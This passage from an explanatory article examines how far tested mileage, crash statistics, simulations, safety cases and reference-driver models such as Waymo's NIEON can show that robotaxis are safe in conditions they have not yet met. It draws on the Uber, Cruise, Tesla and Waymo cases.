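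Koopman also asked whether the difficulty might be a side effect of end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained model does the work that separate programs used to do. Engineers can edit a written rule and check what depends on it, but retraining a model to correct one behaviour may alter others in ways that are hard to find. Waymo's filings don't resolve the question. Whatever kind of software was involved, the August 2025 release shows that a change to prediction can disrupt established behaviour.

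Before it lifts the freeway ban, California's DMV now requires Waymo to complete an update and also provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

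## How much can tested miles prove about conditions not yet met?

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles when California banned them from freeways, but even that many miles are weak evidence about a situation the cars seldom met. The reasons are mostly arithmetic, and they also apply to Uber's laps of Tempe and the miles Cruise drove before its crash.

### A clean record in unchanged conditions

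If every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash, regardless of what happened on earlier miles, the probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Because *p* is small, this is almost exactly e^(−*np*). After *n* miles without a fatal crash, statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a record less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

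According to the NTSB, Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile crash route about 50,000 times by March 2018. That is about 560,000 miles if every run was a full lap, and the NTSB's account of the fleet's earlier crashes mentions no deaths. If there were none, then by the rule of three those miles exclude, with 95% confidence, only a fatal-crash rate above about one per 187,000 miles.

Human drivers do far better than that. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles for 2018, or one every 88 million miles, compared with one every 79 million in 2023 and an estimated one every 91 million in 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate equal to one every 98 million for the first half of 2026. These figures are for deaths, not fatal crashes, and one crash can kill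 several people. Cars a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would still have had a slightly better than even chance of completing Uber's laps without killing anyone.

With Herzberg's death, the same route had one fatal crash in roughly 560,000 miles. The 95 percent interval for a rate based on one crash runs from about one in 100,000 miles to one in 22 million, and even the lowest rate in that range is about four times the human rate. But choosing this route because the crash happened there exaggerates the danger. Uber tested on four other routes around Tempe and in four other places, and a fair estimate would include those miles too.

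### The 275-million-mile calculation

The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, which asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises its central calculation. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars are no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from inverting the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

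Kalra and Paddock concluded from their calculations that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries involving automated cars. GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Peter Ladkin remarked that some members had been making calculations like Kalra and Paddock's for decades.

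Their estimates range from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions, because measuring a rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. A count of *N* random events typically varies by about √*N*. To estimate a rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about 96 events, the number at which 1.96/√*N* equals 0.2. At the 2025 death rate, human drivers travel 8.7 billion miles for every 96 deaths, and a safer car would have to drive farther to reach that count.

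Testing the rate of less severe outcomes takes much less driving. According to RAND testimony, the 2015 rates were 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles. About 3.8 million miles without an injury would therefore be enough to show an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that accurately gauging the safety of automated cars could be impossible until many are on the roads. Only a working taxi service is likely to cover hundreds of millions of miles, so developers get the strongest statistical evidence after the public has been exposed to the risk.

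### When the mix of conditions changes

All of this assumes that future miles resemble past ones. To drop that assumption, divide the miles into conditions, such as dry daylight, heavy rain or a closed lane. If *w* is a condition's share of all miles and *r* is the failure rate in that condition, the overall failure rate *R* is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

Take a car that fails once in 10 million ordinary miles but once in every 100 miles of some rare condition.

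| Share of miles in the rare condition | Ordinary failures per 10 million miles | Rare-condition failures per 10 million miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the second row, the car is the same and the rare condition still makes up only 0.01% of the driving, but the total failure rate is ten times as high.

A test at the old share would probably have shown no failures in the rare condition. Ten million test miles would include about ten miles of that condition and an expected 0.1 failures in it, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the fleet would have to drive 300 miles in the rare condition, which at the old share would take 300 million miles in all.

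Miles driven in rare conditions are hard to sample because they come in clusters. A fleet may drive all its flooded-road miles for the year in one storm, on a few streets, with one version of the software. A hundred such miles are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

Counting encounters instead of miles makes the weakness of a safety record easier to see. Nobody has published how often Uber's cars encountered a person crossing Mill Avenue on foot in the dark. Suppose it happened on one lap in a thousand, or 50 times in 50,000 laps. Fifty encounters without a collision would rule out only failure rates above 6 percent per encounter, however many other miles the cars drove.

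Both terms in the formula can change. A software release can raise a failure rate while the roads stay the same, as one did before Waymo's school-bus recall. Expanding the service area changes the shares. In October 2026, Waymo announced it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities, including Nashville and Orlando.

### Situations nobody has recorded yet

The formula needs a list of conditions, and a developer's list is never complete. A fleet's own records give some indication of how much is missing. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

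Suppose a company logs every unexpected situation its fleet encounters and sorts the entries by type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unexpected situation will be of a type the fleet has never encountered is *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of entries and *N*₁ is the number whose type appears only once. The reasoning is that if each entry is taken out in turn and compared with the rest, only those *N*₁ entries are of a type the rest don't include.

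If a fleet has logged 10,000 surprises in 10 million miles, and 500 of them were of types seen only once, about 5 percent of its next surprises should be of a new type, or roughly one every 20,000 miles.

The estimate gives the total chance of something new, but not what it will be, how the car will respond or whether anyone will be hurt. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort events into types. If they describe each event in enough detail, every entry is unique and the estimate rises to 100 percent. The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same mix of conditions, so it cannot carry over to a new city. A situation also enters the log only if the car's software flags it or a person notices it, so when the software labels a pedestrian as a vehicle with high confidence, the error may go unlogged.

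Koopman argues that when engineers fix each surprise after it occurs, how quickly a car becomes safer depends on whether the surprises come from a few fairly common types or a huge number of very rare ones. In the second case, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the rarest types together make up a large share of all surprises.

Two hypothetical fleets each begin with one surprise per 100,000 miles. The first faces ten types of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles, while the second faces 100,000 types, each occurring once in ten billion miles. In both fleets, engineers permanently fix each type the first time it appears.

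| Miles driven | Remaining surprises, ten types | Remaining surprises, 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One per 100,000 miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| 3 million | One per 2 million miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| 10 million | One per 2.2 billion miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically none | One per 110,000 miles |

The first fleet has almost finished fixing its problems after a few million miles. The second fixes about 9,500 problems in a billion miles and barely improves. The companies could use Good–Turing estimation to distinguish the two cases early if each logged its surprises for a while before fixing any. After 3 million miles without fixes, each log would hold about 30 surprises, but the first would contain many repeats and the second almost certainly none.

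No robotaxi company appears to publish such a log, so outsiders can't tell how heavy the tail is. The second column of results also assumes that each fix helps with only one type. A broad rule, such as slowing down whenever the scene is unclear, could deal with thousands of types at once, and trained software often handles situations that only resemble those in its training data. That is a good reason to expect better progress than the table shows. But such a rule works only if the software detects that the scene is unclear, which Uber's did not do until 1.2 seconds before impact.

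A heavy tail also does not make the total risk high. Both fleets in the example start out equally safe. As long as the mix of driving stays the same, a large enough crash record will reflect the harm from rare situations.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has the largest such record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

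| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

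The crash totals follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are a calculation from those totals that treats the human rate as exactly known.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved its miles from one city to the other would face a very different level of risk even if its driving system stayed the same.

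The comparison counts vehicles in crashes, rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with a human rate of crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

Drivers also fail to report many minor crashes. Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to match. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo does not correct the human rates for the other two outcomes, so they are probably slightly too low.

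Peer reviewers have examined the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo research paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers the first 56.7 million miles. It reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmarks (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and 91 percent fewer airbag crashes at intersections (76 to 98 percent).

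The improvement varies by type of crash. In the figures to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against about 93 expected. They had 88 rear-end crashes that caused an injury, against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48 percent. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Waymo's record does not yet show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths as a separate category. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. After one death, the distance a fleet needs to show that it matches the national human rate of 2025 rises to about 430 million miles. That rate would produce about three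 deaths over Waymo's mileage, but the actual count could easily be one or five by chance. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor comparison for driving on city streets.

Small samples can make a good record look more informative than it is. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. But drivers no better than average would also have had no such crashes about 30 percent of the time (e^(−1.2)). The fall in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta is better evidence because it was statistically significant. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

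### Objections to the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data for covering only pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo answers that its human benchmark comes from the same areas and also excludes freeways. That makes the comparison fair for those streets, but it doesn't extend the result to other roads. The comparison leaves out the freeway construction zones that led to California's ban. Waymo also acknowledges that its cities had no appreciable snowfall, so the comparison doesn't cover snow either.

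Even within a city, Waymo's miles do not perfectly match the human benchmark. Human mileage is available only as an annual average, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. When Waymo suspends service for a flood, its cars drive no miles in the worst weather, but the benchmark still includes people who drove in it. Avoiding dangerous conditions makes passengers safer, but it does not show how the cars would drive in them.

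A second objection is that the record combines miles from many software versions, some long retired. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown fast.

Two editions of Waymo's figures support that reply. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's total mileage rose from 170.7 million to 271.3 million, partly because it added Atlanta. The number of serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers over those totals rose from about 38 to 58, while Waymo's own count appears to have stayed at three. If so, Waymo had no such crashes in the newer miles, compared with about 20 expected of human drivers, and by the rule of three the recent software's rate was at most about 15 percent of the human rate. Waymo's count may still rise, because it classifies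 a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

That is strong evidence about the software's average performance, but injury statistics would not reveal a fault like the one behind the school-bus recall, because Waymo linked no collisions to that fault.

Critics also question the human benchmark, which includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers as well as old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo defends it as the right measure of what happens when its cars replace today's driving. The company would like to compare itself with sober drivers only, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. In a study of 25 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90 percent fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so new equipment explains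 little of the difference.

Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people aboard to be hurt. This probably explains at most a small part of the drop in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much.

### Records that make the software look better than it is

Uber's test miles, unlike Waymo's, were driven with an operator at the wheel, so Uber's record measured the software and the operator together. If an operator catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the crash rate will be a hundredth of the software's dangerous error rate. The 560,000 miles in Tempe could rule out a crash rate above one in 187,000 miles, but under that assumption the software could still have made a dangerous error as often as every 1,900 miles.

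A better record would include what the operators prevented. Uber asked them to log unusual behaviour, but the NTSB notes that the company expected them to take over only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. A list of takeovers might therefore have omitted a harmless misclassification, although the same error could be fatal when someone is crossing the road.

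Human supervision can change as well. Any laps driven before Uber removed the second person from its cars were evidence about a system with more supervision than the one that crashed. Automation complacency may also set in as miles without incident build up, so supervision can weaken even as the safety record improves.

Tesla's data have a different weakness. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it found that Tesla does not learn of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. A car can send its data only if it has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off an explosive safety device, such as an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

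If a manufacturer learned only about crashes in which airbags deployed and compared them with all police-reported crashes by human drivers, its cars would look more than five times as safe as they were. Counting only airbag crashes for both groups would remove this error, but would still leave out crashes the company never learned about. A fair comparison would also need human drivers on the same roads, since Tesla intended Autosteer for highways.

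Gaps in crash reporting can also make Tesla look worse than other manufacturers. Most of the others NHTSA questioned relied on customers to report crashes, so Tesla may have known about a larger share of its crashes. NHTSA therefore based its finding on how individual crashes happened as well as on the number of reports.

Both problems were smaller in Cruise's record because its cars drove with no one aboard, but the company had driven only a little over five million miles when its car dragged the pedestrian. Five million miles without that crash would have ruled out only rates above one in 1.7 million miles. With the crash, the 95 percent interval runs from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. That range contains all of Cruise's own estimate of one in 10 million to 100 million, so the mileage was far too small to confirm or refute it.

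Miles were also the wrong unit for the dragging. The software had to decide whether to move after hitting a person, and it could get that wrong only when a car had hit someone. NHTSA later counted just five collisions with pedestrians in its investigation of Cruise. Even five correct responses would have ruled out only failure rates above about 45 percent. Vogt defended keeping the fleet running by citing the company's overall driving record, but nearly all of that driving had never required the software to make this decision.

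### Testing the rare condition directly

In the worked example, 300 miles of driving in the rare condition would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. A developer needs 300 million miles of ordinary driving to accumulate those 300 miles, unless they can stage the condition on a test track. This is the main argument for scenario tests, in which engineers set up a particular situation and vary its details. Kalra and Paddock recommended them, along with simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies.

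Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's walking speed and angle, which shows how much testers can learn from one situation. If Uber had run similar trials before March 2018, it could have seen, without a real pedestrian in the road, that its software failed to predict a crossing.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show how its software affects the risk of death, so it uses simulation to study fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

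Those results support the view that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But an automated car can be far better at avoiding familiar crashes and still introduce new ones. A collection of human crashes contains only the mistakes that people make, so it would not have led a tester to ask what happens when a wrong lane boundary on a map causes a car to drive off with someone underneath.

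Simulation can also miss perception failures. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, but in many of the crashes the trouble began with how the software interpreted the sensor data. A simulation that supplies each pedestrian's correct position and label tests planning but not perception. Developers can also tune software to pass existing tests, and Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had the same weakness.

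Scenario tests measure how often a system fails in a given condition, and fleet data measure how often that condition occurs. A developer needs both to estimate the total risk, but neither covers a condition missing from the developer's list of conditions.

### Safety cases

Developers bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Waymo's begins with the claim that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks that claim down by type of hazard, sets a standard for each type and collects evidence that a particular version of the system meets it. It uses this evidence to decide whether to release that version, and later checks the crash record to see whether the process worked.

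A safety case can cover situations that a car has not yet met on the road, because it must include reasons for its claims. To claim that a robotaxi is safe after a collision, a developer would have to explain how the car locates the injured person and what it does when it cannot. Reviewers of Cruise's design could have asked why the car would drive away after hitting an object it had identified as a possible pedestrian, which five million miles of driving would not have led them to ask.

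It should also state its assumptions and how the company will find out if one of them is false. Several of the assumptions behind the crashes and recalls were specific enough to check:

- Uber's operators would be watching the road.
- Cruise's map would show correctly where a car could stop.
- A Waymo remote assistant would recognise a school bus with its signals on.

Waymo points out that outside auditors found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. An audit of procedures is useful, but it does not measure how often an assistant gives the wrong answer, and the safety case depends on that rate.

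A safety case can be persuasive and wrong. The developer usually writes it, chooses the evidence and sets the standard for passing. Waymo had a safety case process and still released the version that drove past school buses. Mileage is a useful check because a crash rate does not depend on how well anyone argued beforehand. But it can reveal a mistake in the safety case only after the cars have met the situation in question, so a cautious developer would expand in small steps and watch for early failures before adding more cars.

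## Would a human driver have done better, and does a human record carry over to new conditions?

In most of these crashes, investigators thought an attentive person would have done better than the software. The NTSB found that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. Investigators reached similar conclusions about the crossing trucks. At the emergency scenes, drivers could have seen the hazard for an average of eight seconds. Exponent thought a reasonable driver in San Francisco would probably also have hit the woman, but would have found out what had happened before driving on.

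All of these findings assume a driver who is watching the road. The drivers that robotaxis replace sometimes look away, and sometimes miss things they are looking straight at.

### What drivers fail to see

Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something visible while attending to something else. It can affect a driver whose eyes never leave the road. *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults* (Saryazdi, Bak and Campos, 2019) notes that earlier computer-based tests found it more often in older people.

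*The 'Saw but Forgot' error* describes an experiment that tested what drivers at a simulated road junction remembered of approaching vehicles. Some drivers at times could not report one of the vehicles at all, and 70 percent of those cases involved a motorcycle. The experiment did not measure whether these drivers would have pulled out, so it shows a memory lapse that could cause a crash but doesn't show how often it does.

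Robbins and Chapman (2018), in *Drivers’ Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions*, had drivers in a simulator turn right at a T-junction when they judged it safe, with a car, motorcycle or bicycle approaching from one of three distances. At the farthest distance, drivers spent less time looking at the bicycle than at the car or motorcycle.

About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when people are harder to see. But alcohol, speed and fatigue also contribute to those deaths, so the figure doesn't measure how many drivers looked but failed to see the pedestrian.

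People driving without Autopilot also hit stopped vehicles. In two of the Chandler crashes that Waymo reconstructed, a driver rear-ended a vehicle stopped at a red light (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*).

### Two model drivers in a UN regulation

Researchers can compare an automated car with a good driver instead of an average one by running a computer model of the good driver, called a reference-driver model, through the same simulated situations as the car. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes two qualities such a model needs, which are care, or recognising a risk early, and competence, or handling the car well once the danger is there. According to the survey, an overly careful model could make a car too conservative to be useful.

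UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping on highways in Europe, requires a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". It includes two models for judging whether such a driver could have prevented a crash, and both assume the driver can brake but not steer.

The first model uses fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane, the simulated driver begins to perceive a cut-in, a move into the simulated driver's path. The simulated driver waits 1.15 seconds, then brakes hard if the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. The second model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first.

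Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes recorded in an American study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case, another car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response.

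| | Threshold model | Path-prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing against the person (median) | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Share of those events | Later in 79% | Earlier in 74% |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model's fixed delay explains its collisions, all of which involved a car moving sideways quickly. Suppose a 1.8-metre-wide car is in the middle of a 3.6-metre-wide lane. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it has just reached the lane line when the model is ready to brake. At one metre per second, it is already 0.6 metres over the line. People react sooner to a car that swerves than to one that drifts, but the model takes 1.15 seconds either way.

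The path-prediction model avoided every collision, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. A regulator using the model might call a crash preventable even when no real driver would have reacted to the first slight movement.

Olleja and colleagues think the volunteers were closer to average drivers, or slightly worse, than to competent and careful ones. Two-thirds of those in the 38 events were under 35. This makes the threshold model's late braking more troubling. The selection of events favoured the volunteers in one way, because the driver had avoided a crash in every event, but only three of the 685 events the researchers started from were crashes.

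*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated chance of a skilled, attentive driver preventing a collision depends strongly on how the driver is modeled. The choice of driver model therefore matters when a company claims that no human could have avoided a crash.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless someone takes urgent action. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes NIEON as a consistent, always-attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population".

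NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation. The modeled driver starts with an expectation, for instance that an oncoming car will wait before turning left, and responds after enough evidence has built up against it. Analysts mark when that evidence begins and when it becomes clear. A statistical model, fitted to the responses of real drivers who had their eyes on the road, converts the interval into a response time. A sudden swerve therefore produces a quicker response than a slow drift.

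NIEON then brakes, or brakes and swerves. Its braking reaches 8.3 metres per second squared in less than 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 45 mph would stop about 27 metres after braking began, whereas Uber's software needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits.

Waymo also uses NIEON to set the pass mark in its collision-avoidance tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company can make the test stricter or easier by changing the model's response time, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower group of human drivers. Waymo bases the setting on how much risk it considers acceptable, so it decides how good the human in the comparison is.

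### The fatal crashes in Chandler

The 2021 study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing that the client was Waymo. The researchers left out the roles of motorcycles, heavy vehicles and pedestrians, along with roads that Waymo's cars could not use. The remaining 72 crashes gave 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver.

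| Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by hard braking or steering | Less severe collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver who started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver who had to respond | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because it was almost inevitable. Most of these drivers had run a red light, failed to yield, drifted out of their lane or made a similar mistake, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane will not do the same. The result still shows that Waymo's software avoids common human errors, which is valuable because those errors kill people.

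The second row is a harder test. The software avoided all ten collisions with pedestrians in which the driver had to respond. Nine of those pedestrians were crossing outside a crosswalk or while the traffic had a green light, much as Herzberg was. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four less severe crashes, impact speeds were 13 to 35 mph with the software and 39 to 51 mph with the human drivers.

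In 2022, the researchers compared Waymo's software with NIEON in the 16 simulations that had required urgent action. It avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided ten. The difference comes from two crashes, and if the two drivers were equally good, both crashes would favour Waymo by chance one time in four. The injury estimates are more informative. In all six simulations where NIEON crashed, Waymo's software either avoided the crash or had a lower risk of serious injury, mainly because it responded earlier. But all six involved another vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of danger.

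Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) noted that the original paper was not an independent assessment. An outside firm did the reconstructions, which partly answers that concern, but Waymo still ran its own simulator with its own software.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator modelled the sensors' average performance, including how well the system classified objects. A simulation of average performance could easily leave out an error like the changing labels in Tempe. Waymo's success with the nine crossing pedestrians is therefore good evidence of how its software responds to people it has recognised, but weaker evidence that it will recognise them.

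Koopman (2022), in *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety*, praised using an ideal driver as a standard because it avoids arguments over whether to compare a robotaxi with a tired teenager or a rested professional. But he objected that human crash data contain few examples of mistakes that people rarely make. Waymo's researchers list the same limitation in both studies and point to hazard analysis and other simulations as the way to find such mistakes.

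### Slowing down before the danger appears

Waymo deliberately built another limitation into NIEON. The simulated human takes over only once a conflict has begun, and until then it drives at the same speed and in the same position as Waymo's software. If the software approaches a risky place too fast, the simulated human does too.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing a minor injury. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that Waymo used its model to claim that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

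In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that the comparison ignores what a careful driver would have done earlier. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so a child running into the road was a foreseeable danger. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution in those surroundings.

The published speeds suggest that a slower approach could have prevented the collision. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9, so a Waymo approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped short of the child. If the simulated human also started at 17 mph, the same calculation gives about 10 mph. A person driving at that speed would have stopped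 in time even with the slower reaction that Waymo's model assumed, and probably could have stopped from a slightly higher speed, because a slower car covers less ground before the driver reacts.

The calculation assumes steady braking and leaves out the child's movement. The comparison depends on whether a careful driver would have been driving at 10 mph on that street, which neither the calculation nor NIEON can determine.

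In June, Waymo (2026) announced ReD, short for Reference Driver, a model of human driving. It is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). ReD continually updates its estimates of what other road users may do and selects actions that keep surprises small. It can slow down because a hazard might appear, and it doesn't need analysts to mark up each scene by hand. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check how cautious the model is. An obvious test would be to run it on the Santa Monica crash, starting well before the child appeared.

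Even a good model of one driver would not show whether a whole fleet is safe enough. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a standard, partly because total harm can fall while some of the risk moves to other people. For example, a fleet could save many car occupants but injure more children near schools.

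### Why a short test can be enough for a person

A learner who passes a driving test may drive almost anywhere, including in snow or on roads she has never seen. If the test covers ten miles, finishing it without a crash rules out only crash rates above about one every three miles, by the rule of three. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that American drivers have one police-reported crash every half a million miles, so a learner would need to drive 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that her rate is no higher. No licensing authority asks for this, because examiners already know a great deal about people.

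A driving test is arguably better evidence of how a person will handle new conditions than of how a machine will, because people share abilities that anyone can observe outside a car. They recognise a person who is lying down, carrying a ladder or wearing a costume, and they learn long before they can drive that someone who vanishes from view is still there. A learner who copes with ordinary traffic has shown that she can apply these abilities at the wheel, so her success is also evidence about scenes she hasn't met. A machine may succeed in the same traffic by relying on patterns that hold only where it was tested.

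Uber's software assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow the lane. That would have been right on almost every one of the fleet's 50,000 runs along the route, but it was wrong for Herzberg. Cruise's software did not account for a pedestrian it could no longer track, but few people who had seen the Nissan hit her would have acted as if she were gone.

Suppose two kinds of driver both handle 99.9 percent of familiar scenes correctly, but drivers with broad ability handle 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and drivers with narrow ability handle only 50 percent. Both kinds are equally likely to pass a test made up of familiar scenes, even one that lasts a million miles, so passing it doesn't show which kind a driver is.

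The examiner must therefore base her expectations about unfamiliar scenes on what she believed before the test. If she has good reason to think that 99 percent of applicants have broad ability, she should expect someone who passes to fail in about 5.5 percent of unfamiliar scenes. If she knows so little about a new machine that she gives it an even chance of having broad ability, she should expect it to fail in 27.5 percent. Both have the same test result, so the difference comes entirely from what she already knew about people.

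She can learn more about the machine by testing it on unfamiliar scenes. A driver with broad ability is 1.9 times as likely to succeed in each scene as one with narrow ability (95 divided by 50). After ten successes in ten unrelated scenes, the odds that the machine has broad ability would rise from even to about 600 to 1. The test works only if the developer has not already trained or tuned the software on those scenes.

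### Where human abilities fall short

Human drivers share perceptual weaknesses as well as abilities. The drivers who could not report a motorcycle had normal human perception, and it failed many of them in the same way. People also don't always use the abilities they have. In Austin, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus that five human drivers also passed. Koopman still thinks people do better around school buses overall. He estimates that Waymo's record there is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he doesn't show his calculation.

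New drivers are a more direct problem for the argument. They know as well as anyone that a hidden person still exists, but they crash more often than experienced drivers. Olleja and colleagues cite research finding that less experienced drivers detect hazards "less quickly and efficiently". Passing a driving test doesn't prove that someone drives well. The argument can still hold if it is limited to the claim that people will understand what is in front of them, which is different from knowing where to look or how fast to approach. But a driver who understands a hazard too late may still hit it.

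Many mistakes in ordinary traffic also cause no crash. In 14 of the 38 near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, the cars would not have collided even if the driver had done nothing. A driver's clean record can come partly from other people leaving room or from lucky timing, and that part of the record won't help her in a place where mistakes more often cause crashes.

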